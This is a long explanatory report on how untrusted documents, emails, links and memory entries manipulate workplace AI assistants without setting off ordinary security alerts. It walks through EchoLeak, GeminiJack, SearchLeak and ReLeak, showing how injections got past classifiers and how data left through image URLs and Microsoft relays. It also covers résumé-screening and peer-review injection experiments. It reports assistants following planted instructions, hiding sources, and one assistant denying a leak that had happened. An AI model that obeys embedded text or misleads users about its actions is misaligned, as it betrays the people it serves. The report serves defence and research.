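# Quiet AI security incidents: how untrusted documents manipulate an AI system without setting off malware or credential alerts

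## What a quiet incident is, and what ordinary alarms look for

Many organisations now give their staff an AI assistant built on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting what text comes next. The assistant summarises emails, compares documents, screens job applications and looks things up in company files. Much of what it reads comes from outsiders, such as customers' messages, suppliers' brochures, applicants' résumés and web pages. An outsider can write text meant for the assistant rather than the person using it. The assistant may then give a slanted answer or pass confidential data to someone who shouldn't have it.

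A quiet incident is a security incident in which untrusted content changes an AI system's output or actions without setting off a malware or credential alert. Untrusted content is text or files that someone outside the organisation's control wrote or could alter. The term is descriptive, not an official category. A hidden instruction that the system ignores is an attempt rather than an incident, because it changed nothing. Only the alarms for malicious programs and stolen accounts have to stay silent, so a quiet incident can still be discovered if a more specialised detector fires or somebody notices an odd answer.

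### From question to answer

A model's training does not cover a company's contracts or last week's mail. To answer questions about them, workplace assistants commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Microsoft's documentation describes a typical sequence for 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. An employee types a request. Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents that this employee may open and adds what it finds to the request, a step known as grounding. Microsoft's help pages list the web and files the employee attaches as other possible sources. The language model then writes a response to the enlarged request. According to Microsoft's introductory course, Copilot next makes further searches, runs security and privacy checks and generates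 any commands for the application before it shows the answer.

A language model's context window is the text it receives at one time. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages, regardless of who wrote them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Copilot, points out that the retrieved passages steer the model's predictions. This influence makes the design useful, but it also gives attackers a way to manipulate the model.

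*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from source to answer into six stages. First, the material exists as a source. Second, the system takes it in, cuts it into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a search can match meaning as well as wording. Third, the system picks and ranks candidate chunks. Fourth, it assembles them into the prompt. Fifth, the model generates an answer, and sixth, the system delivers it. An outsider who controls only one source can influence every later stage.

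Permissions do not block this route. Copilot reads only what the signed-in employee may read, which protects one employee's files from another, but that includes emails strangers send to the employee. *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) notes that Microsoft's search index includes even a message's hidden text, which Copilot can then use. The same is true of shared mailboxes, which often exist to receive mail from outside.

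### One stream of text

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the developer's command separate from the visitor's entry, so the database can never run the entry as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent defence. A model handles instructions and documents in the same way, as a run of tokens (words or fragments of words) from which it predicts the next one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable and that developers should plan for the remaining risk.

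Developers label the parts of the context window by source, such as the user or a web page. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well such labels hold. They wrapped identical text in different labels and trained classifiers to recognise, from the model's internal states, which label was present. They then tested the classifiers on text whose style contradicted its label. The model internally represented text that sounded like a user as the user's, even when the label marked it as outside material. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent give up data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion was weakest to 70 per cent where it was strongest. Models often ignore planted instructions, but they do so by judgement, and nothing in the way they are built guarantees it.

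### What an outsider can plant

In an indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system follows those instructions instead of its user's. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the application.

In data injection, the outsider changes how the system judges a document by planting content, such as concealed keywords, rather than an instruction. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew this distinction in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, after examining 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1 per cent contained hidden injections, and more than 90 per cent of those consisted only of data, for example a list of skills in the same colour as the page. (Zhang and colleagues count both kinds as prompt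 injection; here the term covers instructions only.) The paper *ResumeShield* (2026) relays a likely reason why data can work better than a command, which is that many screening systems sort a résumé into fixed fields before scoring it. A command, unlike an invented skill, generally doesn't fit any of those fields.

Knowledge poisoning means adding false or slanted documents to the collection that a retrieval system searches. The term refers to where the text is planted, whatever it says, so it overlaps with the other two. The planted document may contain an instruction or merely a false claim. Knowledge poisoning is distinctive because it persists, since the document can affect every later answer for which the system retrieves it, whoever asks.

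Many assistants also keep notes between conversations, such as a user's preferred tone or current projects. In memory poisoning, an outsider gets an assistant to store an instruction or claim in these notes, so that it affects later conversations. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft (2026), a finance chief clicks a button on a blog that offers an AI summary but also adds a favourable claim about one supplier to the assistant's notes. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare suppliers, and it strongly recommends that one. By then the assistant treats the claim as the finance chief's own preference, and the finance chief has forgotten the blog.

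In training-data poisoning, by contrast, an attacker tampers with the data a developer uses to train a model. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for every customer who uses it. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks confined to the parameters from their survey. Material planted in a document or memory entry leaves the model unchanged, and an organisation that finds the material can delete it.

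These techniques can expose data to someone not entitled to it, or they can worsen a decision. Security engineers call the movement of such data out of an organisation exfiltration. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario of the second kind of harm in a guide to detecting the abuse of AI tools. A finance analyst asks a summarising tool about a news article, and the link contains hidden text in a part of the web address that browsers never send to the website. The tool fails to remove this text and passes it to the model, which writes an unduly negative summary. The tool runs no code and sends nothing out. Defenders can watch the routes a leak would need to get outside, but the misleading summary goes only to the analyst who asked for it.

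### The signal each alarm needs

Endpoint malware detection checks laptops and servers for files that resemble known malware and programs that behave like it, for instance by encrypting a disk or tampering with other programs. A sentence in a document fits neither description. The EchoLeak email contained only text, with no malicious attachment, and Reddy and Gujral assume in their analysis that standard email security would deliver it.

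Sign-in and credential monitoring looks for signs that someone other than the owner is using an account. Microsoft's list of detections for its identity service includes sign-ins from two places too far apart to travel between in the time elapsed, unfamiliar devices, a password that has turned up in a known breach, and a session token (the digital pass that keeps a user signed in) with odd properties. In a quiet incident, the right employee has signed in on the usual machine and the assistant works with that employee's permissions, so identity checks find nothing wrong. Microsoft (2025) lists unintended actions with the user's own credentials among the possible effects of indirect prompt injection. When someone without authority induces a program with authority to act on their behalf, David C calls the program a confused deputy, an older term from computer security.

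A few entries on Microsoft's list depend more on behaviour than on identity and could still fire. One fires when a user opens possibly sensitive files in numbers unusual for that user. An assistant that went through hundreds of files might set it off, if the monitoring counts the assistant's reading as the user's. Another fires when a suspicious rule forwards mail out of the inbox. Microsoft calculates both offline rather than in real time, so they would report the event but not stop it.

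Email filters depend on finding something wrong with the sender, links, attachments or apparent intent. Microsoft's filter, Defender for Office 365, checks whether a message really comes from the domain it claims, opens links and attachments in a sealed environment, and uses language models to recognise attempted fraud that contains no malware. Microsoft (2026) announced that the filter would also detect prompt injection in email, treat it as high-confidence phishing and quarantine it automatically. The feature is limited to customers on the more expensive plans, with a preview that began in July and general release planned for early October. It narrows the gap for instructions that arrive by email, but it does not cover files that come in through a web portal or, going by Microsoft's description, documents that merely contain false claims.

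Data-loss prevention (DLP) depends on recognising sensitive data. Microsoft's version matches keywords and character patterns, validates the matches and looks for supporting evidence nearby, which suits card and passport numbers. According to Microsoft's documentation, DLP for Copilot can block typed prompts that contain such data and keep the assistant from using files with a given sensitivity label, such as "Highly Confidential". It does not scan files that an employee uploads with a prompt. These checks protect a company's sensitive data and do not look for manipulation, such as hidden text in a supplier's brochure. *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports that administrators can now also stop Copilot from basing answers on email from outside domains, a rule that does not require judging the text.

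Two other kinds of monitoring are more likely to catch a quiet incident. Network monitoring can catch a leak if it produces unusual traffic, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address. Some products now look for the manipulation itself. For example, Microsoft's Defender can flag a prompt injection that reaches Copilot from a stored file and identify the file for investigators.

### An invented purchase

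Suppose a hospital wants to buy scanners, and three firms upload proposals to its purchasing portal. The purchasing officer is allowed to read all three, including the prices. So is the officer's AI assistant, which also sends routine letters to bidders. One firm has added white text on a white page to its proposal. The officer can't see this text on the page, but software that extracts the proposal's text picks it up. The hidden text contains invented references from other hospitals and an instruction about the letters.

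The officer asks for a ranking and for a letter to each bidder with any open questions. The assistant ranks the firm first and includes a rival's price in the letter to that firm. Several safeguards failed. The portal accepted the file without comparing the visible page with the extracted text. The system placed the firm's words next to the officer's request with no enforced boundary between them. The assistant could read sealed prices and write to outsiders within one task, and nobody checked the letter before it was sent.

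| Alarm | (a) The firm comes first | (b) The rival's price goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint malware detection | An ordinary document; no malicious program | The same |
| Sign-in and credential monitoring | The officer's normal session | The same; three proposals are not an unusual number of files |
| Email filtering | Nothing; the proposal came through the portal | A normal letter to a known correspondent |
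| Data-loss prevention | Nothing; no data leaves | A number with a currency sign; an alert only if the hospital has labelled the price files or written a rule for them, and applies it to outgoing mail |
| Network monitoring | Nothing | Routine mail traffic; an alert is likelier if the price goes to an unfamiliar web address |
| Prompt-injection detector, if it covers this assistant | Possible for an instruction, unlikely for invented references | Possible, since the leak depends on an instruction |

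The leaked price is in a letter that someone could reread. It is harder to tell whether the hidden text changed the ranking, because the firm might have come first on its merits. The officer could find out only by running the comparison again without the hidden text, and would need to suspect something first. Stricter settings also have a drawback. If the hospital bars the assistant from files labelled confidential, the rival's price cannot leak through it, but the assistant also cannot compare prices, which is part of the job the officer wanted it to do.

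People who study such incidents disagree about which part of this story matters most. Some say it is the letter, because confidential data can leave an organisation unseen. Others say it is the ranking, because skewed advice is the more common harm and the less visible one. A third group thinks most attempts are crude and fail, citing measurements such as those in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found thousands of planted instructions on the web and models that seldom obeyed them. Behind these views are different answers to whether anyone can recognise planted content before a model reads it, whether people discover an incident afterwards, through logs or otherwise, and whether an organisation does better to detect attacks or to restrict what its assistant can do.

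## The view that confidential data can leak unseen

In the hospital example, vulnerability researchers, who attack software to report its flaws to the maker, would worry most about the letter. They hold that one ordinary-looking message can cause a serious breach, and that an organisation cannot tell from a lack of alerts whether it has suffered one. Their main example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, the research team of the start-up Aim Security, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, described it as the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, meaning one that needs no click or other mistake by the victim.

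Aim's own account of EchoLeak is *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025). The basic trick was not new. In a note with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that a dozen products had already leaked private data through links. According to Ravia, earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or could extract only very limited data. EchoLeak had neither restriction, and it worked in a product that large companies use every day.

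### EchoLeak step by step

The attack began with an email, which could come from any address. Microsoft's XPIA (cross-prompt injection attack) classifier is meant to catch planted instructions before they reach the model. Aim's researchers worded their instructions as requests to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI system, and the classifier let the email through. Ravia thinks detecting such an email is inherently difficult, though not impossible, partly because developers have few realistic examples for training a classifier. The email would have looked like business text to an employee who opened it and like any other delivered message to the security team.

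Nothing more happened until the employee asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email as relevant. An email about one subject would match few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one that covered many routine office subjects, intending at least one chunk to resemble whatever the employee asked. They did not know how Microsoft's search worked. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

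This second step had no safeguard separating the outsider's text from the company's own data. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation" (LLM stands for large language model), in which text from an untrusted source causes the model to use trusted data elsewhere in its context without the user's consent. This breaks the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access it needs to do its job. To the employee and the security team, this looked like an ordinary question to Copilot.

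The planted instructions then made the model pick out the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address on the attacker's server. A web address can carry extra text after the server's name, and a server normally records the whole address when a request arrives. Copilot had a safeguard called link redaction, which removed links to outside sites before the employee saw the answer. The filter caught links written in the usual notation but missed another notation that the same formatting language allows.

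So far, the attack still required the employee to click. The researchers removed that step by making the model present the address as the location of an image, which a browser fetches automatically when it displays a page. The remaining safeguard was the content security policy, in which a website lists the domains from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several Microsoft services were, and the researchers looked for one that would forward a request. A route through SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A service belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat program, required no invitation. The browser sent the image request to Teams, which contacted the attacker's server and passed on the confidential data as part of the address.

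Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image. Copilot's answer would not have listed the email as a source, because the planted text also directed Copilot to leave it out. A security team checking the company's network records would have seen a browser contacting Teams, which is routine. The request that delivered the data to the attacker came from Microsoft's servers, outside the customer's network.

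The attack could reach only what was in the model's context, which included the conversation so far, the emails and files Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. A single answer would therefore not have exposed a company's whole archive. But the employee's questions determined what Copilot fetched, and people tend to ask about their current work. Someone preparing a takeover, for example, would bring the takeover papers into the context by asking about them.

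### Nearly five months to a fix

Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. According to Kundu, in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft had a first fix ready by April but held it back when its engineers found further flaws in May. It had initially tried and failed to block the attack's paths in each affected application. Microsoft applied the final fix on its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told reporters that nearly five months was on the "very high side".

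Attackers could still have used the flaw during that time, and it had existed for an unknown period before January. The researchers' case rests largely on this. If a start-up could find the flaw from outside, so could a criminal group or an intelligence service, and neither would have reported it.

Aim Security has given conflicting accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. On its question-and-answer page about EchoLeak, Aim blames Copilot's default configuration and adds that organisations could tag sensitive files or set Copilot to ignore external email. If the setting to ignore external email existed at the time, it would have stopped the attack at the second step, because Copilot would never have retrieved the message. Tags would have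 protected only the tagged files. Under either account, customers who kept the default settings were exposed.

### The same leak in other products

The researchers argue that EchoLeak was more than a single programming error, because similar leaks keep turning up even though it was fixed. In June 2025, the month EchoLeak was disclosed, the firm Noma Security found one in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies, and named it GeminiJack.

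Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* relays Noma's account of the sequence, which was close to EchoLeak's. An outsider hid instructions in an email, calendar invitation or shared document. An employee's routine search later retrieved the planted text. Gemini followed the instructions and put confidential data into the address of an image, and the employee's browser fetched the image.

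The EchoLeak email directed the model to data already in its context, but a GeminiJack attacker could specify a new search, for example for emails from the sales department, as SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* describes. Gemini ran that search across every source the company had connected, so the leak no longer depended on what the employee asked. The data left by a simpler route than in EchoLeak, because the browser contacted the attacker's server directly. A company that kept network records would have had that server's address in them.

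Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its search and indexing systems, and separated it from a related product, Vertex AI Search. Noma wrote that the fix addressed the core problem, which was that instructions were confused with content. But Noma's research lead, Sasi Levi, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether Google removed the weakness or only blocked this one route of attack.

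The third case, SearchLeak, was again in Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time in its search of company data. *SearchLeak* (2026), by its discoverers at Varonis, describes an attack that did need one click from the victim, on a link to a genuine Microsoft address that link filters had no reason to block. The attacker put instructions in the part of the address that fills in the search box, and Copilot carried them out instead of just searching for the words. SearchLeak is a borderline case of indirect prompt injection because an outsider wrote the instructions, but they reached Copilot as if the employee had typed them.

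Two later safeguards then failed. Microsoft made images in Copilot's answers harmless only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it and had already requested the image. The content security policy failed much as it had in EchoLeak, this time because it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which would fetch an outside address to analyse an image. In its demonstration, Varonis extracted the title of an email, and email titles often contain one-time security codes.

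The victim would have seen Copilot "thinking" for a moment and then perhaps an odd response. A security team could have noticed more than in EchoLeak, because the attack left a trace recognisable to anyone who knew its form. Varonis advises teams to look for Copilot search links that contain encoded instructions.

In January 2026 Varonis had already published Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that also began with a click on a genuine Microsoft link. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and that the attack did not affect business customers. Five months later Varonis showed with SearchLeak that an attack starting the same way worked against business customers too. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and, according to Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft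 365*, fixed it in early June.

The newest case comes from the team that found EchoLeak, which has belonged to the security company Cato Networks since September 2025. On 3 December 2026 it published three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. The researchers had used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports. All three started with an email that got past Microsoft's injection defences, and each had its own way out:

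- Copilot put the data into the address of an image, which Bing fetched.
- Copilot created an office file containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's background processing then fetched the link, and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the conversation had ended.
- Copilot ran program code that sent the data straight to an outside server, from an environment that Microsoft's documentation describes as closed to outgoing traffic.

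The cases compare as follows.

| Case | What the employee had to do | What contacted the attacker's server | Reported | Fixed | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question | A Microsoft Teams service | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| GeminiJack | Run a search | The employee's browser | June 2025 | By November 2025 | 8 December 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click a link | Bing | Not stated by Varonis | Early June 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
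| ReLeak | Make a request that led Copilot to process the email | Bing, Microsoft's file processing or Copilot's code environment | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, and later leaks support them. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, which used Bing as a relay, in early June 2026, but by 20 August Cato had reported another leak through Bing. Microsoft had closed individual routes, but the model still did not reliably distinguish between instructions and documents, a problem David C thinks developers may never fully solve. Each new ability, such as creating files or running code, also added another possible route for data to leak.

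Still, each of these attacks needed several safeguards to fail together, and fixing any one of them would have stopped the attack. Microsoft also responded somewhat faster in 2026. It fixed the first ReLeak flaw about seven weeks after Cato's earliest report and the last after about sixteen weeks, while EchoLeak took nearly five months.

### Who could have noticed a theft

The researchers also claim that a lack of alerts proves nothing. For ordinary alarms this is almost exactly right, because evidence changes the odds of a theft only if its probability depends on whether a theft occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the usual alarms stay silent in 99 of 100 thefts of this kind, and always stay silent when there is no theft. Silence then multiplies the odds of a theft by 0.99, which barely changes them. A thorough search that finds nothing is much stronger evidence. If investigators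 search the right records by a method that would uncover nine thefts in ten and find nothing, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were.

Microsoft stated that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral repeat that statement, but two other sources make stronger claims. Ravia writes that Microsoft "confirmed that no customers were affected", and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* states that attackers did not reach sensitive data. A lack of evidence supports those claims only if Microsoft's records were complete enough to rule out a theft.

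Microsoft was better placed than anyone except an attacker to hold such evidence, because it ran the mail service, Copilot and the Teams service that made the final request. Once Aim had explained the attack, Microsoft could in principle have searched for Teams requests to unfamiliar servers just after a Copilot answer. None of these three accounts describes which records Microsoft examined or how far back they went. Microsoft's statement is stronger evidence than the absence of an alert, but an outsider can't tell how much stronger, and Microsoft had a commercial interest in the answer.

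A customer would have had less evidence. The planted email might still have been in the mailbox, but an investigator would have needed a reason to look for it. The network records contained only the contact with Teams.

In some attacks, the customer has no network record of the leak. ShadowLeak, which the security firm Radware found in ChatGPT's research agent, sent data directly from OpenAI's servers. The customer's defences could not observe it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. OpenAI responded by forbidding ChatGPT to alter web addresses. Radware then found ZombieAgent, in which ChatGPT opened ready-made addresses in an order that spelled out the data one character at a time. OpenAI fixed that in December 2025.

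Asking the assistant doesn't always reveal a leak either. The security firm Check Point demonstrated a ChatGPT leak that, unlike the cases above, required the user to paste in a malicious prompt. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the information to a third party, it said no, although their server had already received a patient's details. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* adds that it is unknown whether anyone exploited the flaw before OpenAI fixed it in February 2026.

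### A demonstrated flaw and a known theft

News reports up to 5 December 2026 appear to contain no confirmed case in which an outsider stole an organisation's data by planting text that made a workplace assistant send it out through a link. Microsoft reported none for EchoLeak. Varonis describes a demonstration of SearchLeak and names no victims. Cato said it was not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak, and Punto Informatico likewise knew of no thefts. The researchers have shown that the attacks worked on real products, but this report does not count a flaw as a quiet incident at an organisation until someone has used it against that organisation.

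Coverage often blurs the difference between research demonstrations and real attacks. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on ReLeak in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, whose headline also includes the word "campaign" for an effort to steal data from victims, but the "hackers" were Cato's researchers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was real.

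The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that sorts AI news into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Its page on the GeminiJack flaw, *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), contains contradictory machine-written explanations. One, which fits the known facts, treats the flaw as a hazard because Google fixed it before any harm occurred. Another, attached to a different article about the same flaw, describes direct harm from leaked information.

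The companies that discovered these flaws also sell defences against such attacks. Aim offered protection against this class of attack in its EchoLeak announcement. Cato Networks (2026) launched a product against indirect prompt injection on 17 November, about two weeks before the ReLeak report, and cited EchoLeak in the launch announcement as a reason to want one. Microsoft and Google both changed their products in response to the discoveries, so this commercial interest is no reason to doubt that the flaws existed. But claims that rest on the discoverers' word alone, such as how easily an attack succeeds or how little a customer could have done about it, warrant caution.

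The absence of known thefts is better evidence against extortion than against theft by spies or competitors. Ravia mentions extortion as one use of EchoLeak, and an extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft. If criminals were using such leaks for extortion on a large scale, some victims would probably have said so by now. A spy or a competitor would keep quiet, so the public record is nearly useless as evidence about them. Criminals are at least interested in such attacks. In *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) reported in August that they were developing tools for indirect prompt injection against AI agents.

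## The view that skewed advice is the more common harm

Skewing an assistant's advice is easier than stealing data. A thief has to get the data out of the organisation, and EchoLeak worked only because several safeguards failed. A supplier who wants a contract can use a brochure that the buyer's assistant would read anyway, and the slanted answer goes directly to the person the supplier hopes to influence. Job applicants can do the same with résumés, and researchers with manuscripts. On this view, the usual culprit is a business, applicant or author who wants favourable treatment, and the usual damage is a worse decision rather than stolen data.

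There is good evidence that people make such attempts. The evidence that these attempts change decisions is much thinner.

### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, the use of memory poisoning to promote a company. Its security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts that told an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or something similar. The prompts came from 31 legitimate businesses in 14 industries, including finance, health, law and marketing. One of the businesses sold security products.

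The prompts sat behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and share links. Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a request already filled in, which contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company. Most major assistants accept requests that arrive in a link, but nothing at this step checks who wrote them. As with SearchLeak, the text reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, which makes this a borderline case of indirect prompt injection. The request also isn't completely hidden, because a reader can see the full address by hovering over the button.

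A language model retains nothing once a conversation ends, so the assistant adds its stored notes to the context window in later conversations. The model receives the company's claim as one more fact about the user, without the web page it came from. One click could therefore slant the finance chief's comparison of suppliers. Most assistants let users view and delete stored notes, but Microsoft doubts that users would know how to check them.

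Many of the prompts asked only that the assistant treat a site as a source worth citing. The most aggressive ones added marketing copy, including product features. Microsoft traced the trend to freely available tools, including website plugins, whose makers promote them as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A marketing department can therefore use the technique without knowing much about AI, and may see it as a new form of search-engine optimisation. An assistant that trusts a whole site may also trust strangers' comments and forum posts there, so the technique could help people the company never meant to help.

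The study shows that ordinary companies try this, but not how often. The figure of 50 counts different prompts, not emails or readers, and Microsoft gives no total for the links it examined, so nobody can calculate a rate. A count taken from email also misses buttons on web pages that nobody linked to in an email. Microsoft did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note or whether any later recommendation changed. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a small firm that puts its reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice, are hypothetical. A company can check whether its own staff received such links by running search queries that Microsoft published with the study.

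### Ten résumés for one job

Experiments can measure how much a planted sentence changes a comparison, which the Microsoft study could not do. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten invented résumés for an IT support job. The models were GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The résumés followed one template and differed mainly in years of experience.

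The researchers then added a sentence to one résumé. In some rounds it only praised the candidate, which makes it a data injection, and in others it instructed the model to rank the candidate above everyone else. Neither version added a qualification. The researchers ran each set-up 100 times, shuffling the résumés each time, and compared the candidate's place with and without the sentence. All ten candidates in one pool had five years of experience, the minimum for the job, while the other pool had five candidates with five years and five with ten.

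| Model | Added sentence | Average places gained, all ten equally experienced | Average places gained by a candidate with five years, mixed pool | Average places gained by a candidate with ten years, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 4.1 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

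The average place in a ranking of ten is 5.5, so ten equal candidates who take turns adding the sentence can gain at most 4.5 places on average. DeepSeek's average gain of 4.2 places is close to that limit, which means that one sentence of empty praise usually put the candidate first or nearly first. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini's rankings, but the instruction improved the candidate's place in about 60 per cent of rounds.

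Baxi and colleagues conclude that real differences in quality weaken the effect on average, and that a weaker candidate can occasionally overtake a stronger one. Their figures for DeepSeek and the direct instruction look worse. The five less experienced candidates cannot average lower than eighth place, the average of places six to ten. If each of them used the instruction in turn, as the design implies, an average gain of 6.5 places put them at about 1.5, ahead of nearly everyone with twice their experience.

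Baxi and colleagues also tested what happens when many applicants use the trick. With DeepSeek, the gain shrank with each additional résumé that contained the sentence and came close to zero once about eight in ten did. They attribute this to competition, since the sentence no longer sets an applicant apart when everyone includes it.

Much of the decline occurs because the candidates are competing for the same ten places. If *k* of ten equal candidates add the sentence and take the top *k* places, their average gain is (10 − *k*)/2 places. That is 4.5 places for one candidate, 2.5 for five and only 1 for eight. If all ten add it, the average gain is zero whatever the model does. A small gain therefore doesn't show that the model has become harder to manipulate. Honest applicants still lose as many places in total as the others gain, though the experiment did not examine the effect on them.

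Manipulation seems to be rare enough to benefit the applicants who use it. Zhang and colleagues found hidden injections in about 1 per cent of real résumés, and in an experiment by Baxi and colleagues, an injection brought the largest gain when only one résumé contained one. But the experiment gave each model the full text of every résumé at once, whereas many employers' systems first sort the text into fixed fields. It also tested only one job and two models, and did not model who would be interviewed or hired.

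### Hidden instructions to an AI reviewer

In peer review, specialists judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Some reviewers now give the manuscript to a chatbot, often against the rules. Some authors have hidden instructions to the chatbot in their manuscripts in case a reviewer does this.

Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, found that such instructions usually worked. They hid text in papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini. All the papers were published before November 2022, before chatbots were in wide use. Across 5,600 trials, ChatGPT followed the hidden instruction in 78 per cent of cases and Gemini in 86 per cent. Torrielli (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review*, reports that the team used 100 papers and uploaded them through the chatbots'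 ordinary web pages, as a reviewer would.

The success rate depended on the hidden instruction. ChatGPT followed instructions to write a glowing review in 93 per cent of trials, and Gemini did so in 86 per cent. For instructions to write a harsh review, the figures were 53 and 79 per cent. The team also tested an instruction to include a particular phrase, which conference organisers might use to catch reviewers who rely on AI. Both chatbots followed it about nine times in ten.

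The effect of hidden requests for positive reviews is hard to interpret, because chatbots tend to praise papers anyway. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden instructions could push acceptance to 100 per cent, but also that many models leaned towards acceptance in more than 95 per cent of their reviews. *Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test with two papers that a conference had rejected. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them average ratings of 8.3 and 8 without any hidden text, so a request for a positive review had little room to raise them. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) tested a hidden request on 1,441 papers and found that the average rating rose by only about 0.35, to 7.21.

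Torrielli's figures for harsh reviews and for the particular phrase show more clearly that hidden text can dictate what a review says, because a chatbot would seldom produce either without being told to. An author who wants praise may still gain little from hidden text if the AI reviewer would have been generous anyway.

Stronger models also resist hidden instructions better. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, April 2026) reports roughly 40,000 grading trials. Each model marked 72 student essays and 72 research papers out of ten, with and without a hidden demand for full marks. The researchers set the marking scheme so that ordinary scores fell near the middle, which left room for them to rise.

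Across three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the hidden text raised scores by about 2.6 percentage points, or a quarter of a mark out of ten. Scores from Claude and GPT-5.2 barely changed, but those from Gemini 3 Pro rose by more than a full mark on the longer papers under some conditions. Scores from GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the résumé experiment, rose by nearly two marks on average.

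Wanjura and colleagues used simple demands, whereas Torrielli's team worded its instructions to blend into the document, so the newer models may have done well partly because their test was easier. The two studies also measured different things. Torrielli's team counted how often the chatbot complied, but a chatbot already inclined to praise a paper can comply without changing the score it gives. The change in score matters more to someone who relies on an AI grader, and it differed greatly between models.

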